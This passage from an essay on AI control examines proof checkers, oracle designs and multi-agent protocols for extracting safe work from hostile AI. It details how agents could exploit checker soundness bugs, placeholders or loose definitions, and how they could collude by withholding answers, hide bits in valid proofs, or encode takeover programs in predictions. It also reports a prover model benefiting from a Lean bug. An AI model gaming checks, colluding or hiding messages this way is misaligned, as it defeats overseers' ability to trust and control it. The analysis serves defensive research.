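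This deliberately narrow notion of compliance covers rules about a bounded range of cases or a finite stretch of time, such as a car's distance from other vehicles during a recorded journey. Avni and colleagues exclude free-form prose, the authenticity of the inputs and the correctness of the specification. A tax return therefore complies if it is calculated correctly from an employer's signed but false statement of earnings, or if it uses a loophole the tax office failed to notice.

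Avni and colleagues consider the ledger their main contribution to security. It would help a court decide who was responsible for a bad decision, so it works as an incentive, and incentives work less well against rare disasters and saboteurs. The town with the dam benefits more from the check that takes place before anyone acts.

### Does Gödel's theorem rule out a secure checker?

The filter in Christiano's 2010 thought experiment, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, is an automatic proof checker. One commenter objected that nobody could ever build a secure one. He took Gödel's incompleteness theorem to imply that for any filter complex enough to be useful, there must be messages that make it behave in unexpected ways, and that a sufficiently clever AI would find them.

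A proof checker can catch invalid proofs despite Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic and computer-checkable proofs has statements it can neither prove nor disprove. The checker tests each step in a finite list, so it never has to decide whether a bare statement is true. If the AI submits a supposed proof of an unprovable statement, at least one step must break the rules, and the checker rejects it. Some participants in the discussion also pointed out that the theorem itself presupposes a program that checks proofs correctly.

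The theorem does limit which proofs anyone can find. Some safe programs may have no proof of safety in the system the principal has chosen, and rejecting them loses useful work but lets nothing dangerous through. The loss may be small, since engineers normally design programs to work for understandable reasons.

A certificate from Lean shows that a statement follows from Lean's axioms, but it is worth little if those axioms contradict one another. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) works out how much the principal has to assume. Many safety claims have the form "the program never does the forbidden thing at any step", where a computer could test any particular step. Logicians call these Π₁ statements. If such a claim were false, the program would do the forbidden thing at some specific step, and the proof system could prove this by running the program up to that step. If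 the system had also proved the claim, it would contradict itself. So to trust a proof of a Π₁ statement, the principal need only assume that the axioms are consistent.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so the assumption that it is consistent has to rest on something outside it. One participant in the 2010 discussion accepted this and was willing to risk the universe on the consistency of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Lean's logic assumes much more, but a hidden contradiction in it still seems a much smaller worry than an error in the program that applies it.

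The commenter who raised Gödel made a stronger argument about software. He argued that hackers keep finding new ways to break programs, and that companies spend billions on testing because attempts to prove large systems correct have failed. Another participant answered that those systems are 100 to 100,000 times as complicated as a proof checker. This difference is a good reason to expect fewer bugs in a checker, but it doesn't show that there are none.

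### Proofs from authors who want to cheat

*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest attempts at a proof, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones meant to mislead. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category.

An author can mislead readers even if the kernel accepts no false step. Lean has a placeholder that lets people assume a result and prove it later, and a proof that contains one still compiles. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports an audit that rejected 19 of 44 compiled AI-written proofs because they contained this placeholder. The algebra project's rule against assumptions outside a short trusted list would have caught them. Ordinary proofs need at most three standard axioms.

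Sometimes the fault is in the software around the kernel. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that let a tactic report success even though no theorem had passed the kernel's normal check. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI system trained to write Lean proofs, depended on this bug. The model need not have intended to cheat. If developers reward a system whenever Lean reports success, training will favour anything that produces such a report, including exploiting a bug.

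A Lean file can also contain programs that run on the principal's computer while Lean builds the proof, and a malicious one could take over the machine. In May 2025 Jason Rute, a contributor to the Lean forum, argued for a tool that people could reasonably use on proofs from adversaries, including AI systems, and wanted any failure of the tool treated as seriously as a fault in the kernel (Rute, 2025). The Lean developers now recommend a tool called comparator for high-risk cases, including "unaligned AI".

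With comparator, the principal writes the theorem's statement in a separate trusted file. The tool builds the author's submission inside a sandbox, which is meant to keep it from affecting the rest of the computer, and exports the finished proof as plain data. Outside the sandbox, Lean's kernel checks the proof again, and the principal can have an independently written checker do the same. Comparator also confirms that the author has proved the principal's statement and used only permitted axioms. The principal still has to trust the sandbox, comparator, the checkers, the logic, the computer and the statement.

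### When the checker is wrong

A soundness bug is a fault that lets a checker accept a proof of something false. The standard test, given by Bolan and colleagues, is whether someone can use the fault to get a certified proof of the proposition "False". Anything follows from a contradiction, so one such fault could in principle let someone certify any claim about the dam.

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in many proof assistants, including Isabelle, one of the longest established. In the 2010 discussion, one participant claimed that bug-free checkers already existed, while another estimated that very good software contained about one error per 10,000 lines. At that rate, a 2,000-line kernel would have roughly a one-in-five chance of containing any error. Lean did worse in 2026, when its developers released fixes for at least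 four soundness bugs in the kernel between 22 July and 21 August.

Patrick Hulin found the first of these with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. That one did not affect people who used comparator, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), but the next one did.

On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture, a famous unsolved problem, is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if one repeatedly halves it when it is even and triples it and adds 1 when it is odd. The disproof was invalid, but Lean accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* records that the developers had a fix ready an hour after another researcher reported the underlying fault.

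The second checker failed because, according to the postmortem, the two checkers had unrelated bugs and the proof exploited both. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), which attacks the whole enterprise of automated proof, instead blames blind spots that the two programs shared. Because nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) advises anyone who may face malicious proofs to keep both programs up to date.

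The criticism fits one of the August bugs better. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) reports a false proof that both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted. The developers believed that a third checker, lean4lean, did not have this fault. Lean4lean had the July fault, however, because its author had carried over that part of the design from Lean's kernel. An up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the July proof, and lean4lean would probably have rejected the August one. A principal who required all three checkers to agree would therefore probably have accepted neither proof.

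This is fairly good evidence for independent re-checking, but it doesn't justify multiplying the checkers' error rates together. That calculation applies to random faulty proofs: if two checkers each accepted one in a hundred, and their failures were unrelated, one in ten thousand would pass both. A hostile author instead looks for a proof that passes every checker, and Kumar's file shows that a single proof can combine two unrelated faults. Lean's instructions for comparator describe the benefit more carefully, saying that with nanoda switched on, the guarantee requires only one of the two kernels to be correct.

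*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* lists two further remedies: proving the kernel itself correct in another formal system, and keeping it small enough for people to check. AI systems can also help find faults. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) reports that adversarial testing by AI found three soundness bugs, and the developers have added further defensive checks. However, an untrusted agent that found a fault would have good reason to hide it and exploit it later. A principal who uses AI to test the checker should therefore not rely only on the agent whose proofs will be checked.

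### The machine and the statement

Even a correct kernel needs a computer that runs it correctly. Lean's instructions list the operating system and the hardware among the things users must trust. The August release also fixed a fault in the software that manages the kernel's memory and stopped using old versions of an arithmetic library that could give wrong results in rare cases. Checkers that did not depend on those components would not have been affected, which is a reason to run the second checker on different software and, ideally, a different machine.

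Formal proof can so far cover only part of the hardware. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Lean's kernel checked the step from a circuit's specification to the first design files. Two later steps used a different kind of tool, which tests whether two descriptions of a circuit are equivalent, because no general program existed to bring those descriptions into Lean. The project had three checkers, each built by a different AI agent, and they disagreed twice before the agents reconciled them.

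The theorem's statement is harder to secure than its proof, because no checker can compare the statement with what the principal meant. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* gives an example. Somebody wants to prove that every prime number above 2 is odd, but writes a theorem about every prime number that equals 4. Lean accepts the proof because no such primes exist, which makes the theorem vacuously true. The theorem has the right name and mentions primes and oddness, but it doesn't show that any prime is odd.

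Even experts can miss errors in a formal statement. In January 2026 AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, quickly proved the formal version of an inequality needed for a project on prime numbers, but that version was wrong. Tao (2026) explained in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* that it used whole-number division, which drops the remainder, where he had meant ordinary division. As a result, 3/2 became 1 and n^(3/2) became n. An AI coding assistant had translated the inequality from his notes, and Tao thought the fault was probably his own for not reviewing the translation carefully enough.

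An untrusted author can also exploit a definition to get work past the checker. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a group of AI agents in which Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks because of a shortcut in a definition, without a real proof of the intended result. Similarly, if the town with the dam let the engineers define "gate", they might leave out the emergency gate and then truthfully prove that no gate ever opens at the wrong time.

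*Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) recommends letting the verifier check the answer while a human checks the question. Checking the question is usually much less work than reading the proof. One collection of ten machine-checked results came with a list of twelve main statements, so a reader who wanted to check the translation could read those instead of 249 pages (noze, *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*). The reader also has to check every definition the statements use. If the agent is hostile, the principal should write the statement and its definitions, or get them from someone other than the agent. For a theorem about whole numbers, a competent mathematician can do this in an afternoon. It would be much harder for the town to express in a formal language what it means for the valley to be safe.

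## Can an answer be taken from an adversary without letting it choose which answer?

Even with a sound checker and a careful specification, many control programs would pass, and the town's engineers choose which one to submit. A hostile team would pick the one that does the most damage in ways the specification left open. In 2010 Christiano devised a way to take that choice away from the agent, but he later concluded that it fails because agents can influence the result by refusing to answer. Later designs for question-answering AIs, and for groups of AIs that check one another, face a similar difficulty.

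### How a correct answer can do harm

An answer can be correct and still carry a message. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano gives the example of a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, that also encodes a threat terrible enough to make readers give its author more influence. A program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies might also be a destructive AI.

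The more correct answers there are, the more information an author can send by choosing among them, up to log₂ N bits for N answers. If a proof has a thousand places where either of two steps would be valid, its author can hide a thousand bits in it, enough for about 125 letters of text, and the checker will accept every version.

The principal could have the filter look for harmful content as well as errors. However, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) proved in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, for some language models and some kinds of harm, no efficient filter outside the model can tell harmful output from harmless. Christiano's approach was to give the author no choice about which answer to return.

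### One bit from each genie

Christiano's thought experiment involves a genie that is far more intelligent than all human scientists and engineers combined and wants to destroy civilisation. It lives in a bottle and can reach the outside world only through a filter that the bottle's owner controls. The owner can destroy the genie or release it into another world, from which it cannot affect ours. The genie cares more about being released than about anything else, including destroying civilisation. The owner can summon as many new genies as he likes.

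The owner asks each genie a single question, for example whether it can find a proof, exactly 500 bits long, of a certain theorem. The genie has ten minutes to submit one. The filter, a proof checker, then tells the owner only whether it received a valid proof. If it did, he releases the genie, and otherwise he destroys it. He never sees the proof, and he puts his next question to a new genie.

The filter always reports after exactly ten minutes, however early the genie submits its answer. If it reported as soon as the genie submitted, the genie could send about nine extra bits by choosing which of the 600 seconds to submit in.

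A genie cannot falsely claim to have a proof, because it must submit the proof to the filter. It can cheat only by withholding a proof it could have found. The owner destroys any genie that does this, along with any that honestly fails, because the filter cannot distinguish the two cases. One commenter, Jack, wondered whether the genies facing destruction for honest failure might go on strike. Christiano replied that a strike would make no difference, because nothing they could submit would produce a "yes".

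To obtain a whole proof, the owner first asks for a proof one digit long, then two digits, and so on until some genie succeeds. He then works out the digits in order. He asks whether a proof of this length starts with 0. If one does, he asks about 00 next. If none does, the first digit must be 1, and he asks about 10. He ends up with the shortest proof the genies can find, or the first in dictionary order if there are several of that length. Christiano thought the genies would then have no influence over which proof the owner received, in a strong sense that he admitted was hard to formalise.

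Oscar Cunningham, another commenter, suggested asking just one genie for a proof and a second proof that no shorter one exists. Christiano answered that a hundred clever people might prove the Riemann hypothesis in a hundred years, but he very much doubted that they could show their proof was the shortest. So the owner's only evidence that no shorter proof exists is that no genie submitted one.

The answer might be dangerous even if nobody chose it. If almost every cure for cancer would also wipe out humanity, the first cure in dictionary order probably would too. The method is meant only to stop a genie from picking a rare lethal cure when most cures are harmless.

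### A trillion digits in about 80 questions

The procedure takes roughly two questions per digit, so a proof with a trillion digits would need about two trillion genies. Christiano described a faster version that needs about 80.

The owner can find the length by repeated halving. He asks whether there is a proof of at most half a trillion digits, then asks about the middle of whichever range remains. Forty questions are enough, because 2⁴⁰ is slightly more than a trillion.

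He then thins out the proofs of that length with random constraints, a technique that computer scientists Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani devised. A constraint might pick out about half of the digit positions at random and require them to contain an even number of 1s. About half of all possible strings satisfy it. If there are N proofs of the right length, the expected number that satisfy k such constraints is

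N/2ᵏ,

so when k is close to log₂ N, only one or two proofs are likely to remain. The owner doesn't know N, but he can find the right k by halving again. He draws up a long list of constraints and asks whether a proof can satisfy the first 500 billion of them, then the first 250 billion or 750 billion, and so on. This takes about forty more questions. Finally he lets one genie send him a complete proof, because only one should be able to get through the filter. (Extra steps, which Christiano only sketched, make the chance of two survivors negligible.)

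The commenter jimrandomh objected that so few answers were not enough to identify the first proof in dictionary order. Christiano agreed and said the faster method produces a random proof instead. The random constraints determine which proof, and the final message supplies its digits.

### What one withheld answer changes

Suppose a small puzzle has exactly three solutions, 0110, 1010 and 1011, and the owner already knows their length. He needs four more questions to determine the digits. The table compares what happens if every genie is honest and if the first one withholds an answer.

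| Digit to settle | All genies honest | First genie withholds |
|---|---|---|
| First | Does one start with 0? Yes | Does one start with 0? No |
| Second | Does one start with 00? No | Does one start with 10? Yes |
| Third | Does one start with 010? No | Does one start with 100? No |
| Fourth | Is 0110 a solution? Yes | Is 1010 a solution? Yes |
| Result | 0110 | 1010 |

The first genie could have submitted 0110, but by submitting nothing it moves the result to 1010. If the harmful solution is 1011, the last genie must also withhold 1010, so that the owner concludes the final digit is 1. The filter works correctly in both cases, and the owner still gets a correct solution. But he can no longer be sure that no genie chose it, which was the reason for asking so many questions.

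The faster method is easier to subvert. Suppose the first random constraint requires an even number of 1s in the whole string, which rules out 1011, and the second requires an even number of 1s among the first and third digits, which rules out 0110. Honest genies would leave the owner with 1010. But if every genie submits nothing whenever there is a constraint, he will conclude that the puzzle has only one solution and ask for it. The last genie can then send whichever of the three it likes. For a trillion-digit proof, at most about forty genies would have to be lost for the last one to choose freely among all the proofs of that length, and the owner would read the whole message.

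### Would the genies cooperate?

A genie that withholds an answer dies, so the scheme's safety depends on whether any genie would choose to do so. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, thought that the genies might cooperate even if they could not communicate. Under his timeless decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were also deciding for every other agent that reasons in the same way. Each genie could predict that the others were in a similar position and settle on the same plan, if one plan stood out.

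Another commenter, jsteinhardt, suggested such a plan, in which every genie could aim for the first proof in dictionary order that contains a harmful message to humanity, and refuse to submit anything that would lead the owner to a different proof. The genies would not need to share a goal. In nshepperd's version, one genie wants paperclips, another staples and a third buckets, and the message leads people to build an AI that makes some of each.

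Christiano accepted that nshepperd's plan would defeat the scheme if the genies cared enough about its results. But he had assumed they cared more about their own release. A genie that wanted only to produce its first paperclip as soon as possible would gain nothing from an empire of paperclips later. Christiano said he could let such genies talk to each other freely, because none had anything to offer a genie that was about to be destroyed.

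Jimrandomh put this in terms of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. An honest answer betrays the other genies' plan. But if each genie cares above all about its release, the genies would also rather all be honest than all withhold, so there is no dilemma. He thought the real weakness was the assumption about what genies want. A genie that took over our world might undo its punishment in a way the owner had not foreseen.

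Christiano had noticed a similar danger in the AI version of his scheme, where the operators reward or punish the AI by pressing one of two buttons. The AI might accept punishment now if it expected a future AI, which it had helped to escape, to press the reward button many times. He concluded that the AI must care most about which button gets pressed first, unless the operators could destroy all information about what it wanted, so that no future AI could reward it. Another commenter, DanArmak, thought that keeping any goal stable while an AI modified itself might be the hardest part of making an AI friendly. Christiano expected this to be easier for a goal as simple as getting a button pressed.

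Vladimir Nesov asked why the owner needed so many genies. If threats made them honest, he could ask one of them for the shortest proof it could find. If threats didn't work, the genies would act as a single decision-maker however he divided up the questions. Christiano replied to the first point that the owner can't punish a lie he can't detect, and that the only lie possible under the scheme is failing to submit a proof. This reply works if each genie thinks only of itself, but not if the genies choose a common policy.

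In April 2012 Wei Dai, who had worked on decision theories of this kind, returned to the question of a common policy. He asked Christiano to consider genies that decide whether to cooperate before they know which of them will be able to find a proof, and pointed to a puzzle from his own *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. In the puzzle, a powerful being has based the world on the millionth digit of π. If the digit is even, a staple-maker controls a universe that could hold 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. If it is odd, a paperclip-maker controls a universe that could hold 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. Before either knows the digit, both would gain by agreeing that whoever wins control will hand it to the other, because each would then have a one-in-two chance of 10²⁰ of what it wants instead of 10¹⁰. The puzzle is whether the paperclip-maker, on learning that the digit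 is odd, should keep a bargain that it never made but would have made before it knew.

The toy puzzle shows how this reasoning could defeat Christiano's scheme. The owner asks eight questions, since he must first try lengths one to four. If the genies are honest, he releases three and destroys five. If the genie asked about the first digit withholds its answer, the totals stay the same, because the next genie can then say "yes" where it would otherwise have failed. A genie that doesn't yet know which question it will get has a three-in-eight chance of release under either policy. It therefore loses nothing by agreeing to the policy that also harms the owner, and would prefer that policy even if it valued its release above everything else. The genie asked about the first digit has a reason to back out only after it hears its question.

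People disagree about whether a rational agent would keep such a bargain. One participant in the discussion of Wei Dai's puzzle argued that an agent with a good decision theory always does what it would have committed to in advance. Another first thought the winner should keep everything, since it knows it has won and the loser has no leverage, but later said he no longer knew how to think about such decisions. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* reports that a group including Christiano worked on a variant of the puzzle in September 2013 and found an approach that seemed to work. The question was still too unsettled to risk a civilisation on the genies' answer.

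The commenter cousin_it had raised a related fear in the original discussion. An AI that considers many possible worlds outside its box might gamble on all of them at once, or conspire with other AIs it has never encountered. It might infer from its own program that people run many AIs in boxes. Another participant doubted this, because learning that much from so little information might take unlimited time and memory.

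Christiano's genies need to infer much less, because the owner's questions pass information from one genie to the next even though the genies are otherwise isolated. A genie that hears the question "Does one start with 10?" can tell that an earlier genie produced no solution starting with 0. If it can also see that 0110 is a solution, it has good evidence that the earlier genie sacrificed itself for the plan.

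Christiano replied to Wei Dai that the scheme doesn't work. He later added a note to *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* saying that it "doesn't work at all" and directing readers to Wei Dai and cousin_it. (He thought that his earlier post on encrypted containment had held up surprisingly well.)

### Which assumption fails

Nobody in this discussion showed that real agents would cooperate in this way, but the owner needs good reason to believe they won't. In a note he added before giving up the scheme, Christiano said he would first need a way to prove statements of the form "a rational agent will do X", and that nobody could do this.

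The coordination argument rejects the assumption that each genie decides by itself after learning its question. It holds even if the filter, the one-bit reports and the fixed timing all work as intended and the genies value release above everything else. The owner can therefore still trust every "yes", because the filter has checked it, but he cannot treat a "no" as evidence that no answer exists.

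How much this matters depends on the agents. If the town put forty engineers in separate rooms and asked each of them one question, strangers with different grudges would probably not arrive at a common plan that required some of them to go to prison. A group that had agreed on such a plan beforehand might carry it out. Copies of one AI system are a harder case because they would tend to reason alike, so each could predict what the others would do by considering what it would do itself.

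Jsteinhardt suggested two fixes. First, the principal could use agents whose goals conflict so strongly that no common plan would suit them, although nshepperd's example of paperclips and staples shows that merely different goals are not enough. Second, the principal could ask only questions with one correct answer. An agent asked for the two prime factors of a number can supply them or fail to, but cannot choose a different pair. The town would find it hard to phrase its request this way, because a programmer can rewrite any control program in countless equivalent ways.

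Even when only one answer is possible, an agent can influence what the principal does next by refusing to give it. If the engineers never deliver a proof for the safest design of the dam's controls, the town may turn to a second design that suits the engineers better. The town could fix its list of questions beforehand, so that a failure on one doesn't shape the next, and it could replace any team that fails at a task others manage. Both precautions help only if the town has some idea how hard each task should be. Interactive proofs can sometimes show convincingly that no answer exists, which would rule out a refusal.

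### Short answers

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke (2017) also tried to make use of a dangerous agent by limiting what it can say. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, they considered question-answering AIs, or oracles, that can affect the world only through their answers. They assumed, as a worst case, that at least one possible answer would persuade or trick people into releasing the AI, and that release would earn it the largest possible reward. An intelligent system free to choose its answer would therefore always give that one.

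To exclude dangerous answers, the low-bandwidth design makes the AI choose from a list that people have drawn up and believe to be safe. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no". If nobody can list the safe answers, the principal can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

This design needs no proof checker, because the AI earns its reward from what happens afterwards. Suppose the list names the companies on a stock exchange, and the principal wants to know which will perform best next week. The AI's reward for naming a company that comes r-th out of L companies is

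(L − r)/(L − 1).

With eleven companies, the AI earns 1 for naming the best performer, 0.5 for the sixth best and 0 for the worst. The reward can also depend on a person's opinion. To find out which of several research projects to support, the principal could fund the AI's choice and another picked at random, then reward the AI according to how much better a person judges its choice to have turned out.

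However, an AI that earns its reward this way may prefer an answer that comes true because people act on it. For example, investors might buy the shares it names and push up their price. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions for which the best answer would be the same whether or not the AI said anything. A question about tomorrow's rainfall meets this condition better than one about next week's share prices.

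The AI must also care only about the reward for its current answer. If it cares about later rewards, it can build a dangerous message from several individually harmless answers. Two separate AIs could do the same. Suppose the principal trusts any message of up to 5 bits but wants an answer with 1,024 possibilities, which takes 10 bits. The principal could ask one AI for the first half and another for the second. Each half would be one of 32 safe messages, but nobody has shown that all 1,024 combinations are safe. If the principal cannot judge one half without the other, both AIs can contribute to a message that gets them released.

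Collusion is easier here than among Christiano's genies because neither AI has to sacrifice itself to collude. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose verifying each part, rewarding the AI and switching it off before asking for the next part. Christiano's procedure meets that condition only for a "yes", because the owner moves on after every "no" without knowing whether it was true.

### Answers that nobody reads

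Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, does not limit the length of an answer. It rewards the AI only when nobody reads what it wrote. On most occasions the operators switch the AI off without rewarding it, then read its answer. On a few random occasions, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call erasures, the operators hide the answer from everyone, and an automatic system later scores the prediction against what happened.

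Let F be the quantity to predict, such as a company's profit, o the AI's answer and E the event of an erasure. If the score is −(F − o)², its expected value after an erasure is

−Var(F | E) − (E[F | E] − o)²,

where Var is the variance, a measure of how much F varies, and E[F | E] is its expected value given an erasure. Nobody reads o in that case, so o cannot affect F. The AI can change only the second term, and its best answer is o = E[F | E], the outcome to expect if nobody sees the prediction. An answer that tricked its readers would earn nothing, because the AI gets no reward when it has readers.

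*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains the same point by tracing what affects the AI's reward. The real world, where people read the answer, does not affect the reward, so the AI has no incentive to influence that world. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model the AI uses for planning. It also explains that such predictions are useful because someone who asks about future dangers hopes to prevent them, and an AI that aims to be right would otherwise have an incentive to phrase its warning so that it came true.

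Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When nobody saw the prediction, the profits ran from 25 down to 0. When people did see it, a company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would have been plus 60 per cent of the prediction. For example, a company due to make 6 made 7.8 if the network predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero for the hidden predictions but not for the published ones. This is the intended result, but it gives a principal a less accurate forecast whenever the forecast itself changes events. The experiment provides little evidence about hostile agents, since the network was neither able nor planning to escape.

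The method works only for questions that the automatic system can score. If a doctor wants to know whether a treatment works, someone must test it after the AI's answer is erased. The scoring system must also resist manipulation. And if one AI's answer is erased, nobody may ask a second AI the same question, because the first might then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

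That last restriction is related to a wider problem with running several counterfactual oracles at once. If there are two, people may still be reading the second's answer when the first's is erased. Each could use the last few digits of its answer, losing almost no accuracy, to encode a program that would take control and give the other the highest possible reward. An AI that considers only the consequences of its own answer has no reason to do this, since the program would help only the other. Two AIs that reason as Yudkowsky's genies do might well help each other.

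*Underspecification of Oracle AI* distinguishes several separate choices in an oracle's design. One is whether the AI considers only what its predictions cause or reasons more broadly. Another is whether it considers the effect of one prediction on others. Calling an AI an "oracle" settles neither. A principal who cannot inspect an agent's reasoning may not know which kind he has, so it is safer for him to use one counterfactual oracle at a time and ask for rounded numbers. He would also have to be sure that nobody else was running one.

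### Letting the agents judge one another

Negozio (2025), in *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol*, proposed a different approach to agents that might conspire: keep several very different superintelligent AIs in separate boxes and have them assess one another. Each AI can modify itself, with the others' approval, until it believes it shares human aims. It then submits a proof of this in ordinary language, along with an automatic record of its hardware and software. The other AIs look for flaws without seeing each other's verdicts. Correct verdicts earn reputation, and an AI is released if it has a high reputation and several other high-reputation AIs accept its proof. Humans don't judge the proofs or the verdicts, since they might be too slow or accept a false proof.

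The verdicts need some standard of correctness, and Negozio takes it from the AIs themselves. He compares this to a professor whose students say a flat tyre made them miss an exam. She separates them and asks each one which tyre it was. Their answers will agree if they are telling the truth and will probably differ if they are lying. The protocol therefore looks for the largest group of AIs that usually agree with each other and accepts that group's majority verdict as the truth.

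Negozio supports this with a theorem. Let honest AI i give the wrong verdict with probability εᵢ, which is less than one half. If their errors are independent, honest AIs i and j agree on a given item with probability

(1 − εᵢ)(1 − εⱼ) + εᵢεⱼ,

which is always more than one half. If both are wrong 5 per cent of the time, they agree on 90.5 per cent of items. The theorem assumes that any pair with a dishonest member agrees on exactly half of them on average. With enough items, the two rates become easy to tell apart. For ten AIs and 200 items, with a threshold for agreement of about 70 per cent, the theorem puts the chance of picking out the wrong group at no more than about one in 100,000.

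The mathematics is sound, but the assumption about dishonest pairs removes the problem the protocol has to solve. An AI that gave honest verdicts on 99 items out of 100, and lied only about proofs that mattered to its plans, would agree with honest AIs about 90 per cent of the time and join their group. Dishonest AIs that all chose the same simple policy, such as always reversing the true verdict, would agree with each other almost perfectly. If they outnumbered the honest ones, the protocol would accept their verdicts as true.

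Negozio argues that isolated AIs could not settle on the same lie, because there are infinitely many false definitions of good behaviour and only one true one. But the AIs need only one lie that stands out, and "always say the opposite" seems a fairly obvious candidate. The professor would have the same trouble if most students thought of the same tyre when asked to name one.

The protocol also forbids hidden messages. An AI that reports one earns a very large reward, and the protocol terminates the sender if the consistent group confirms the report. Negozio treats a message that nobody detects as one that nobody received, but an ally could read a message and not report it. The reward would tempt an AI that wanted only reputation, but an AI that expected more from the conspiracy would keep quiet, as Christiano's genies might.

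Negozio lists several other limitations, including the lack of any method for building sufficiently different AIs or secure boxes, and the greater risk of an escape with more AIs. The protocol also lacks a protection in Christiano's scheme, where a genie could withhold a proof but could never get a false one past the filter. In Negozio's protocol, the untrusted agents are the filter, and if they approve a false proof, the principal releases a superintelligent AI into the world.

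## What can be checked when there is no short proof, or when the answer rests on human judgement?

A formal proof lets people check a claim without trusting the agent that made it, but some true claims have no proof short enough to write down, and others depend on human judgement. A verifier can check many of the claims that lack a short proof by asking random questions. Claims that depend on judgement are harder to check. Some protocols need only a few human opinions, but they work only if a second agent is willing to expose the first one's lies, or if the conclusion doesn't depend on any single opinion.

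### Checking a calculation with coin tosses

Suppose the engineers multiply two tables of numbers, A and B, each with n rows and n columns, and report the product C. Each of the n² entries in C combines a row of A with a column of B and takes n multiplications, so the ordinary method takes n³ in all. The only proof the engineers can attach is the calculation itself, which the town doesn't want to repeat.

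In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a quicker check. The town tosses a coin n times to make a list r of zeros and ones. It multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the answer with C times r. If C is the true product, A(Br) equals Cr whatever r is. The check uses three multiplications of a table by a list, each taking only about n² steps.

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). The true product has the rows (2, 1) and (4, 3), but the engineers report a matrix C with a 5 in place of the 3. If the town draws r = (1, 1), then A(Br) is (3, 7) and Cr is (3, 9), which exposes the error. If it draws r = (1, 0), both are (2, 4) and the check misses the error.

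A wrong table passes at most half the time. To see why, take any wrong entry and suppose the town tosses the coin for that entry's column last. The difference between the two sides in that row has one value if the coin gives 0 and a different value if it gives 1, so at most one of them can be zero. Twenty independent repetitions therefore miss an error less than once in a million. For tables with 10,000 rows, they take about six billion steps, while the ordinary method takes a trillion multiplications.

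This limit applies to every wrong table the engineers might send, because the uncertainty comes from the town's coin tosses and not from any assumption about the engineers. A saboteur who can choose the mile on which a self-driving car crashes still can't control how the coins fall. The town must toss the coins after it receives C, because engineers who knew r in advance could hide an error in any column where r had a zero.

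### Questions that the prover cannot predict

An interactive proof extends this idea to several rounds of questions and answers. The coin toss in the warhead inspection was one example. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the two standard requirements, completeness and soundness. Completeness means an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim. Soundness has to hold against any prover, however powerful.

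Suppose the engineers claim that no relabelling of the junctions turns one 50-junction wiring diagram into another. The town can't check every relabelling, because there are more than 10⁶⁴. Instead, it secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the diagrams, shuffles its labels and asks the engineers which diagram it started from. If the claim is true, engineers with enough computing power can always tell. If the diagrams differ only in their labels, the engineers can only guess, because the shuffled copy could have come from either one. After twenty correct answers in a row, the town has very strong evidence that no relabelling exists.

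The questions have to be unpredictable. If the engineers could work them out beforehand, they could write down the whole conversation and hand it over as an ordinary certificate. Interaction without randomness therefore covers only the problems in NP.

Randomness makes interaction far more powerful. IP is the class of problems that an interactive proof can settle with a polynomial-time verifier, and PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Adi Shamir proved that the two classes are the same. PSPACE contains all of NP and, most researchers believe, a great deal more, including the problem of finding perfect play in many board games on boards of any size.

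### The sum-check protocol

Shamir's proof builds on a method for checking a very long sum, the sum-check protocol. A tiny example shows how it works. The prover claims to know the total of

g(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ + x₁

when x₁ and x₂ each take the values 0 and 1. The four values are 0, 0, 1 and 2, so the true total is 3.

Both parties do their arithmetic in a finite field, here the numbers 0 to 6, and replace every result with its remainder after division by the prime 7. The prime has to be larger than any total that could arise, or a false total of 10 would look the same as 3.

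The prover first sends a formula for the sum over x₂ alone, leaving x₁ as an unknown X. An honest prover sends

g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = X + 2X = 3X.

The verifier checks that the formula's values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total, then replaces X with a random number from 0 to 6. The prover must then show that the formula's value at that number equals a sum over x₂ only. They repeat the step for x₂, and at the end the verifier calculates g once himself. The table shows an honest prover and one who claims a total of 5, when the verifier draws 4 and then 3.

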